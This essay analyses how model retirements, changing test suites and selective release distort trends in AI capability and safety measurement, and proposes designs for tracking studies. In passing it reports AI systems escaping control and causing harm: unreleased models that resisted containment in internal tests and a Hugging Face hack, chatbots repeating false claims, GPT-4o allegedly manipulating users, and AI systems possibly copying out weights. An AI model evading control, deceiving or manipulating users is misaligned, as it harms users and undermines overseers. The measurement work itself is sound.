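Errors in the human times are larger but may have little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the slope of the trend line unchanged. An error that grows with task length would change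 the slope. This could happen if METR had assigned its most skilled testers to the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

### Old scores in a new trend

The 196-day trend since 2019 combines scores from two versions of the test. METR can plot them on one chart because both versions use human time as the scale. But a minute on the old version isn't always equivalent to a minute on the new one. Between the two versions, the horizons of the seven matched models changed by anywhere from a 57% fall to a 55% rise.

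The horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 might also have changed. If the new version had halved them, the doubling time fitted to those three models and the seven matched ones would have fallen from 196 days to 179. The actual effect may have been smaller, because the weakest models' horizons depend mostly on very short tasks, and the tasks METR added all came from a collection of longer ones.

The same three scores determine the early end of both lines, and the slope of a line that covers almost seven years is hard to change by altering only its later points. The unchanged figure of 196 days therefore does not independently confirm the old trend.

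### Linking models through shared benchmarks

Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, offers another way to compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simple version to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly the score rises with capability. If capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Software finds the values that best match all the known scores. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero.

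Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0 and α is 1 for every benchmark. A now-retired model scored 50% on A, so its capability is 0. A newer model scored 73% on A, so its capability is 1. It also scored 50% on a later benchmark, B, so B's difficulty is also 1. The retired model never took B, but the formula predicts it would have scored 27%.

In this example, everything known about B depends on one model. If the newer model's developer had trained it on similar questions, raising its score on B from 50% to 73%, B would seem as easy as A. Every model that had taken only B would then get a capability rating one unit too low. Estimating both B's difficulty and its α also requires at least two linking models with different capabilities.

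Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and got very similar results when they varied this rule. The remaining data were sparse, with 1,324 scores out of a possible 6,802, or 19%. Some of those scores came from outside sources that had tested different models with different software.

Overlap helps little if the shared benchmark is far too easy or too hard. With an α of 1, a model four units below a benchmark's difficulty scores 1.8%, and one six units below scores 0.2%. On a test of 100 questions, those two models could easily get the same score. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks for this reason.

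The choice of linking models also matters. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If most of the linking models came from Anthropic, the coding benchmark would look easier than it is for other companies' models. Retirement could create this imbalance, because some providers keep their models available longer than others.

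By this method, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Ho and colleagues also found that capability is closely related to METR's horizons. In that relationship, a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long, which implies a doubling time of about four months, although the article's main text rounds it to five. The result resembles METR's revised trend but doesn't independently support it, because the conversion is based on METR's earlier horizons.

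### When models and software change together

A trend in agents' scores can also reflect better harness software. Suppose an old model scored 30% with an old harness and a new model scores 60% with a new one. The software accounts for 20 of the 30 points if the old model would have scored 50% with the new harness, but only two if it would have scored 32%. Once the old model has been retired, nobody can run it with the new harness to find out. A tester can still run the new model with the old harness, but the difference may not apply to the old model, because a harness may help one model more than another.

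*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether recent models had improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones. It compares models released before and after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering. Testers had almost never run the newer models with the older harnesses, so METR's data couldn't show whether the model or the harness had produced a gain on hard tasks.

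Much of the apparent gain on hard tasks needed no special explanation at all. In METR's data, progress seemed to have moved from short tasks to long ones. Meng and colleagues reproduced most of this pattern with a formula in which each model has a single ability that applies to every task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of success. If ability rises by two units, success on an easy task might go from 95% to 99%, while success on a hard one goes from 5% to 28%. The model has improved equally on both, but the easy task leaves little room for a higher score.

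To remove the effect of harnesses, Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, where models write solutions to programming problems without tools. The data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. The researchers estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then checked whether newer models did better on the hard ones than these estimates predicted.

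The effect was 0.40 units under the most cautious assumption, enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. Most of the newer models had one attempt at each problem, while the older ones had ten, but a simulation suggested that this difference didn't create the effect. The finding applies to short programming problems and doesn't show whether long agent tasks follow the same pattern.

### Measuring mainly the best models

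METR and the research group Epoch AI usually fit their trends to models that set a new record at release. This protects the trend from ordinary survivorship bias, because a record stays on the chart after the model is retired. It also saves work, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. But the trend describes the best available model and could rise quickly even if most models hardly improved.

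Choosing record-holders also favours lucky measurements. Suppose ten successive models all have a true horizon of 100 minutes and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The highest measured horizon will typically be about 170 minutes, so a chart of records would show progress where there was none. This effect can explain only a small part of METR's trend. The new horizons rose by six and a half doublings between the March 2023 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about three quarters of a doubling in this example.

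Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the choice of models affected its conclusions. Besides the record-holders, it analysed the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they had set a record. It also analysed two daily series, one of which prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same each time. Three of four capability measures showed faster progress, including METR's horizon and an index based on the method of Ho and colleagues.

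The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared. On the other three, the best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast. A single curve through all the models can therefore bend upwards when one kind of model replaces another at the frontier.

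These checks can't include models that nobody measured. METR says its list isn't a complete record of the most capable models and that it prioritizes evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI. After its May 8, 2026 update, the list still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If any of them would have set a record, the chart shows that level of ability arriving later than it did.

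### The November 2026 update

The revised tasks also soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, and from May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, it published results from a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the models' abilities as growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

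In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are far longer than earlier ones and that the best models' horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times are estimates, because it is difficult to time people on such long tasks. Even in the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

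A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, looks faster than the 131 days METR found for models released since 2023 but slower than the 89 days for those released since 2024, so the comparison depends on the starting date. The January revision also changed the doubling time by 36 days with the models held fixed. A difference of about 20 days between two sets of tasks is therefore too small to show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

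The update also includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Faisal says that a year earlier every model had scored "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". This is evidence of improvement on one task, but METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use.

Repeating the seven-model check on the new tasks would be difficult. By November 20, providers had retired at least three of the seven (the March 2023 GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4), and METR may not have run them on the new tasks before they were retired. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could link the two versions at the upper end of the scale, but in January most of the shift in the trend came from the lower end. A correction based only on recent models could therefore miss the lower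 end, which matters most for the slope.

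## Safety and transparency averages, and models never released

Many published trends in AI safety and governance are based on scores for companies or products instead of individual models. A company that retires a model stays in the data, but the publisher can still change which companies it scores and what it asks of them.

### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. It has 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data, and a company earns one point for each sufficient disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to 41, back to about its 2023 level.

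| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Average | Average of the six companies in every edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The original 100 | 37 | 36 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | 58 | 54 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | 43 |

The rise in 2024 hardly depended on the sample, since the six companies gained 18 points and the whole panel gained 21. But the method changed, because researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023, while companies filled in reports in 2024. Those reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. The gain in transparency was real, although the index itself prompted much of it.

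The sample matters much more for the 2025 decline. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports their earlier scores.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
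| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

In one passage, Wan and colleagues give 2025 scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) that are lower than those in the table, but only the table's scores fit the published average.

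The four newcomers averaged 21.5. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the website of the centre that publishes the index, lists DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The five companies that left had averaged about 63, judging by the overall average of 58. The formula for stayers, newcomers and leavers then splits the fall of 17.3 points as follows:

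- companies in both editions: −6.1
- newcomers: −8.5
- leavers: −2.7

About two thirds of the headline fall therefore comes from the change of companies.

Even the 6.1-point difference mixes different kinds of change. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral didn't in 2025, so the researchers compiled reports for them from public sources. For the seven companies that wrote reports both times, the average fell only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1. The fall was this small largely because of IBM and Writer, since the other five all scored lower. The median change was −6 points for both the seven and the full nine.

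The missing report can't explain all of Mistral's fall, because the company did become less open. Its flagship model had open weights in 2024 but closed weights in 2025.

None of the newcomers submitted a report either, so part of their −8.5 points may come from how the researchers collected the information. Companies whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25, compared with 54 for the rest. But secretive companies may also be less willing to submit a report. On six indicators that depend on inherently public things, such as open weights or terms of use, companies that submitted no report still averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the others.

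The effect of the new indicators is harder to isolate. Some are stricter, such as one that used to give companies a point for any clear description of several capabilities but now requires them to list those they specifically optimised for. Others are more lenient, and a company that lacks a figure can get a point by naming the supplier that has it. A uniformly harder test would affect only the 6.1 points for the nine companies, so it can't explain the newcomers' part.

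The cleanest comparison would use the nine unchanged indicators for the nine companies. Wan and colleagues examined these disclosures, mainly through examples. They also list information that companies stopped publishing. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs no longer gives the size of its training data.

Companies became less open in some respects, but the 17-point fall greatly overstates the change at a typical company. Wan and colleagues list differences in companies, indicators and reporting methods as possible causes of the fall, and make the comparison for the nine companies. *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), mentions the new criteria next to the headline figures but doesn't adjust for them.

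### Safety grades for six, eight and nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to grade AI companies from A+ to F for its AI Safety Index. The index covered six companies in 2024, eight in December 2025 and nine in summer 2026.

Only Meta failed in the first edition, according to a magazine report quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By 2026 xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had failing grades, and the share of failing companies had doubled from one in six to one in three. But among the five large American companies in both editions, one failed each time, first Meta and then xAI. DeepSeek and Mistral weren't in the first edition.

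The other four of those five companies improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a C+ for Anthropic, which had a C in 2024, and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had D+ or lower. Meta, which had an F, rose to fourth place. These comparisons assume that the reviewers applied the same standard each time. If they became more lenient, the grades overstate the four improvements and understate xAI's decline.

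The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. On its scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 and an F is worth 0, the companies' grades average 1.08. Leaving out Mistral, which came last, raises the average to 1.20, an increase of less than half the step from a C to a C+.

A newcomer can also push existing companies down a ranking, but only if it places above them. xAI fell from fourth to seventh between the last two editions, but Mistral's arrival can't have caused that because Mistral placed last.

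In their most serious finding, the reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This finding doesn't depend on an average, and all four companies were in the 2024 edition, so it describes a change within companies. They are also the four whose overall grades rose, which is possible because the grade covers many other practices.

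### The same ten chatbots a year apart

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly asks popular chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The list of products was the same on both dates, so the increase didn't come from adding or dropping products.

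The models behind the product names changed. ChatGPT, for example, had switched to GPT-5 by August 2025. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), AI companies had also given their chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions. The trend therefore describes what users of these products encountered, and it can't show whether any particular model got worse.

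The fall in refusals also affects how to read the doubling. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's figures for questions that the chatbots declined to answer, and subtraction gives the share in which they corrected the false claim:

| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
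| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

Corrections also became more common. Among the questions chatbots answered, the share of false claims rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, well short of doubling. This comparison is still imperfect, because the questions chatbots declined in 2024 may have been the ones they were most likely to get wrong.

The chatbots improved on another of NewsGuard's measures, the fail rate, which *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) defines as the share of responses that either repeat a false claim or give no answer. That rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year. The press release for the anniversary report says that the "average fail rate doubles", but it uses the term for false claims alone. Whether the chatbots appear to have become safer depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure.

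Two months a year apart are also weak evidence of a trend, because the results vary so much from month to month. In July 2025, eleven chatbots repeated false claims in 20% of responses, so the rise from July to August was almost as large as the rise over the whole year. The chatbot missing in August can't explain the one-month rise, because even if it had never repeated a false claim in July, the other ten would have averaged only 22%. Other possible explanations include harder claims in August, changes to the products and chance.

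The results for individual chatbots, reported by The Decoder, are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each was asked 30 questions. If the answers are independent, a rate of 40% would then have a standard error of about nine percentage points. Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 47% of them a year later, a change too large to be ordinary noise. That change accounts for more than a quarter of the rise in the average.

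NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported better results than NewsGuard's earlier audits, but the two sets of results can't be linked without shared questions. NPR and two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions about false narratives pushed by China, Iran and Russia, and NPR said the chatbots did "surprisingly well". NPR also tested search engines, and foreign propaganda may be easier or harder to recognise than the claims in the earlier audits.

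### Screening before release

Developers test models before release and may retrain or hold back those that behave badly. A falling misbehaviour rate among released models can therefore come from better training, stricter screening or both.

Suppose a developer trains ten models in a year. Five misbehave in 10% of test runs and five in 30%, and the developer releases them all, so the average across released models is 20%. The next year it trains the same mix but releases only the better five. The average drops to 10%, although training hasn't improved. Outsiders would have measured the same 10% if training had improved enough that all ten misbehaved in 10% of runs and the developer had released them all.

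The effect of screening depends on how much the candidates differ. If their rates follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the developer releases only models below a limit c, the average for released models is

μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ

This is the same ratio as in Heckman's correction for exits. If the candidates have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points, releasing the better half gives a public average of 16.0%, and releasing only the best quarter gives 13.6%. If the standard deviation is close to zero, the candidates behave almost alike and screening barely changes the average.

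Part of the apparent gain may be due to luck, as with private variants on the Arena, and that part would disappear if someone tested the released models again. Developers can also screen only for what they measure, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update showed.

Unlike holding a model back, retraining changes the model that people use. But if a developer retrains a model until it passes a particular test, the model's score on that test may improve more than its behaviour elsewhere.

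### Models that outsiders don't see

Some of the most capable models never enter public panels. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. There is also public evidence of the models' abilities, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

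If companies withhold these models because they are hard to control, an average over public models will look better than one over all existing models. The report can't be used to estimate the difference, because its sources are anonymous and it gives no misbehaviour rates. According to Mills, people at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. If the companies do, a chart of public models could show capabilities levelling off while internal models kept improving.

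Companies also keep models private for reasons other than safety. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that one of these, "Model 2", performed noticeably better on many internal tasks, and that staff used it heavily for coding and producing data. Counting every unreleased model as one that failed a safety test would therefore exaggerate the amount of screening.

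Other models enter public panels late or in a restricted form. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, the company said it would soon release the model broadly but initially limit its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. An outside tester without that access would measure what ordinary users could do with Astra and might underestimate its full capabilities.

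A tester can calculate worst-case bounds for retired models, but usually not for models that were never released. The calculation requires the number of missing models, and outsiders rarely know how many a company left unreleased.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can sometimes see part of the missing evidence. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers Model 2 as well as the company's released models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the report's argument that misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. The three METR researchers describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review.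 Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers didn't change their conclusions while the company reviewed their work.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Unpublished material can therefore make a reviewer's assessment less favourable, but these examples concern the quality of monitoring and don't show whether withheld models misbehave more often than released ones.

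METR had much more access for two reviews it published in November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

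More access didn't let the public check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers can learn METR's conclusion and the kind of evidence behind it, but they can't recalculate the result.

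One such review, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but a risk assessment at one date doesn't provide a trend. To measure the effect of screening, outsiders would need scores for released and withheld models on the same test, and the reason each withheld model wasn't released. Until they have those, screening is a plausible explanation for part of any fall in public misbehaviour rates, but they can't tell how large a part.

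### Screening as a safety gain

Screening can also be an effective safety measure. In the example with ten models, people who use the released models encounter misbehaviour half as often as before, whether the developer trained better models or rejected bad ones. For a chart of what users encounter, 10% is the correct figure without adjusting for the rejected models.

That defence applies only to people who use public models. A company may rely on a withheld model for its own work, as Anthropic does with Model 2, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withheld models can also harm people who will never have access to them. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face.

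The distinction also matters for predictions. If better training brought the rate down to 10%, the rate would stay there even if the developer released every model it trained. If screening lowered it, the rate would return to 20% as soon as the developer dropped its limit, for instance to keep up with a competitor. Some employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back even when that costs it money.

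## Designing a tracking study that outlasts its models

Testers can plan what to save from each model before its provider retires it. Facchini's first round, for example, lacks the model name returned with each answer, and nobody can collect it now.

### Before the first round

The tester should first choose the question, because it determines which models to test and when:

| Question | Models to test | When |
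|---|---|---|
| Do new releases behave better than earlier ones? | Each new model and its predecessor | Soon after release |
| Does a model change after release? | The same model names every time | At regular intervals |
| What do users encounter? | The models people use, weighted by use | On fixed dates, through the same apps or services |

The tester needs a rule for which models are eligible, such as every generally available text model from eight named companies. The published list should include eligible models that the tester didn't test, with the reason for each. If twelve models were eligible and the tester measured seven, readers can calculate bounds for all twelve only if they know that five are missing.

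Researchers should also write down the rule for adding successors before they have any results. Providers' recommendations are a poor basis for the rule because they can change. Anthropic now recommends Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Claude 2, but Opus 4.8 didn't exist when it announced Claude 2's retirement in January 2025. A better rule would be to add the next generally available model in the same product line, and to record the line as ended if there isn't one.

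Retirement schedules can help researchers choose the interval between rounds. Anthropic lists the earliest possible retirement date for each of its 16 active models. If a study starts in early December 2026, 11 of the 16 should still be available for a second round six months later, but all 16 could be retired within a year.

### What to record in each round

For every request, the tester should save the model name requested, the name returned, the date, the settings, any system prompt and the complete raw answer. A mismatch between the two names can reveal a replacement that causes no error. Google has deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro, and according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, requests for it have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1.

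The access route matters too, because a developer, a cloud company and a reseller may offer the same model with different versions or default settings. Dong and colleagues found that no major publication venue's checklist includes the route. They propose one that covers the route, the model's retirement status, the number of calls, the cost, and how others could replicate the work after retirement. For that last item, authors can release the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or state that exact replication will be impossible. A substitute lets others check the method, but it can't show how the retired model would have behaved.

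*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of AI models that grade essays, shows how to keep such records. Its software saved every request and response word for word in a store that allowed additions but no changes. Each model graded every essay at least three times to measure random variation. To detect changes during the study, every model also graded the same 12 essays at the start, when the date changed, and at the end.

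Those 12 essays used a temperature of zero, which the newest Claude models reject. Google also deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026. Testers who use such models can ask each fixed question several times in every round and compare the distributions of answers. Kaplan also recommends testing safety with reasoning switched on and off, where the model allows both.

Testers should keep prompts and grading rules on their own machines, because providers retire testing tools as well as models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its Evals platform and for prompts stored in its API. Anyone who keeps the only copy of a test there could lose it while the models it measured are still running.

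### Reference models and saved answers

An open-weight model on the tester's own machine provides a fixed point of comparison for the whole study. The tester needs to keep the weights, the software that runs the model, the settings, and the template that turns a conversation into the model's input. Several reference models with different scores are better than one, because testers can't use a model that never misbehaves to detect that a judge has become more lenient.

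A reference model has to stay the same, so a study should run it from a local copy. A company hosting an open model can change the software or run the model at a different numerical precision. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave AI models a graduate economics exam, used the gateway OpenRouter even for open models and logged which company served each answer. Its stated reason is that the study measures models as people actually reach them. That is a good reason to include hosted models in a study of what users encounter, but not to use one as the reference.

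Saved answers can show whether the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the current judge regrade a fixed set of them at regular intervals, mixed in with new answers.

With both kinds of check, a tester can narrow down the cause of a change:

| What changed by more than chance | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Grades for saved answers | The judge |
| Scores of local reference models, but not grades for saved answers | The tasks, prompts or testing software |
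| Scores of a hosted open model, but not of its local copy | The host's software, settings or weights |
| Scores of one closed model only | That model or the provider's software |

A new judge may be stricter about one kind of answer and more lenient about another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* ran its main test on proposals, then repeated it on 48 code reviews and found a shift of a different size and direction. A correction based on answers from 2024 may therefore be wrong for answers from 2026, so the tester should add answers from recent models to the saved set in each round.

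Keeping an open-weight judge on a local machine avoids forced upgrades. According to Kaplan, even an imperfect judge can detect change, because its biases cancel out if they are the same before and after. It would miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots, though. That risk probably grows as the tested models become more capable than the judge, so it would be sensible to have a newer judge grade the same answers as the old one for several rounds.

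When money is short, a tracking study should test closed models first. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which presents two collections of AI-written text, samples closed models while they are available. It doesn't routinely sample open models, whose weights can be archived for later. The paper came too late to sample the original GPT-3, which it describes as "probably lost forever". A tracking study can also postpone testing most open models, but it needs to run its few reference models in every round.

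### Bridging runs

A bridging run links the old and new versions of an instrument by testing one model on both. Models suit this role better than people, who can rarely answer every question in a large set, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out.

A tester who waits for a retirement notice may have very little time. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, giving the 60 days' notice it promises. On December 1, Google announced that requests for Gemini 4 Argon would go to another model from December 15, nine weeks after Argon's general release. Access can also stop for reasons outside a provider's control, as when the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model. It is therefore safer to do bridging runs whenever the instrument changes, on as many available models as possible.

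If a model is about to be retired before the new test exists, the tester can give the model a reserve of extra questions, some easier and some harder than the current ones, and include some of them in later versions of the test. Even one late run can matter, as METR showed by running the March 2023 GPT-4 on its new tasks.

Suppose that newly released models misbehaved in 24% of runs on an old test, and that a year later the next releases misbehave in 26% of runs on a new one. Four other models took both tests:

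| Model | Old test | New test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 15% | +5 |
| Q | 18% | 28% | +10 |
| R | 26% | 28% | +2 |
| S | 34% | 41% | +7 |

Scores average six percentage points higher on the new test than on the old one. Subtracting six points from 26% gives 20% on the old scale, so the apparent rise of two points becomes a fall of four. The differences do not clearly grow with the old score, which supports subtracting a fixed number of points instead of dividing by a common factor.

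### How the link's error affects the trend

The six-point link is itself an estimate. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the change is

√(SE_old² + SE_new² + SE_link²)

where SE_old and SE_new are the standard errors of the two averages, and SE_link is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of bridging models. In the example, SE_link is 3.4/√4, or 1.7 points. Suppose each average has a standard error of one point. Ignoring the link's error gives a 95% interval of −6.8 to −1.2 points for the change, which looks like clear evidence of improvement. Including it gives −8.3 to +0.3, and the correct interval for only four bridging models is wider still.

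If the tester has already run the four models many times, further runs would barely narrow the interval, because the spread comes from real differences in how the new test affects each model. Adding bridging models would narrow it, to between −7.2 and −0.8 with 16 models and the same spread.

An error in the link moves all the converted scores together, so adding more old models to the chart doesn't average it out. Software that treats every point on a trend line as independent will therefore report too narrow an interval. The errors also accumulate with each revision. After four revisions with independent link errors of 1.7 points each, the combined error is 3.4 points.

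The slope of the link between old and new versions of a measure can also be uncertain. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared seven models measured on both versions of METR's time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the slope between old and new horizons was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Dividing METR's old doubling time of 165 days by this slope gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR published, but uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of 119 to 162 days.

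*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 to 31 shared models, if they had the same noise and spread of scores as the original seven. It recommends choosing bridging models from different families and across the whole range of earlier scores. METR's matched models can't serve as bridging models for much longer. According to the providers' schedules, the last of the seven in METR's main table will leave its developer's own API on January 22, 2027.

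### What to report

A report on a changing panel should let readers separate changes in the models from changes in the sample. Suppose that in the earlier example of ten models, 14 models were eligible in the first round and 15 in the second. The report could then include this table:

| Item | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible models | 14 | 15 |
| Tested models | 10 | 10 |
| Stayed / left / entered | | 6 / 4 / 4 |
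| Average of all tested models | 28% | 19.2% |
| Average of the six that stayed | 20% | 22% |
| Original ten, with no assumption about the leavers | 28% | 13.2% to 53.2% |
| Original ten, if the leavers' average moved by at most five points | 28% | 27.2% to 31.2% |

The last row shows that the original ten models may hardly have changed, even though the average of all tested models fell a lot. The bounds matter mainly when the test is new or the provider can change the models.

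If the report links different versions of a test, it should give the number of bridging models and the link's standard error. Kaplan's method fixes in advance how small a change has to be to count as no change, so the tester can't choose a convenient limit after seeing the results.

### Preserving weights and giving access

In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its public models and of models with significant internal use. But preserving a model's weights doesn't let outsiders query it. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". For now, requests for most retired Claude models return an error.

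Claude Opus 3 is an exception because researchers can apply for API access to it. Anthropic says it intends to grant access liberally, but it hasn't committed to the same for other models. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. A well-funded laboratory could perhaps use this to finish a bridging run, but it would have to negotiate with OpenAI's sales team and couldn't count on getting access.

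*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI in July to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them if it wasn't ready to publish. As of October 11, OpenAI hadn't responded. A petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, notes that xAI has published the weights of two older models, Grok-1 and Grok-2.5.

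Publishing weights gives researchers the most durable access, but the developer can't take them back. The coalition argues that GPT-4o is safe to release because OpenAI rated its cybersecurity, biological and autonomy risks as low. Those ratings don't cover the harm alleged in lawsuits, that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Most tracking studies only need to send questions and save the answers, so API access would be enough, and the provider could keep its safeguards in place.

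Someone could steal even privately stored weights, or an AI system could copy them out. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* concludes that Anthropic should break its promise if it finds that a model has dangerous abilities, for example in building biological weapons. This is a serious objection to an unconditional promise, especially one that covers unreleased models. It is weaker for most retired public models, since the company must also protect the weights of newer, more capable ones.

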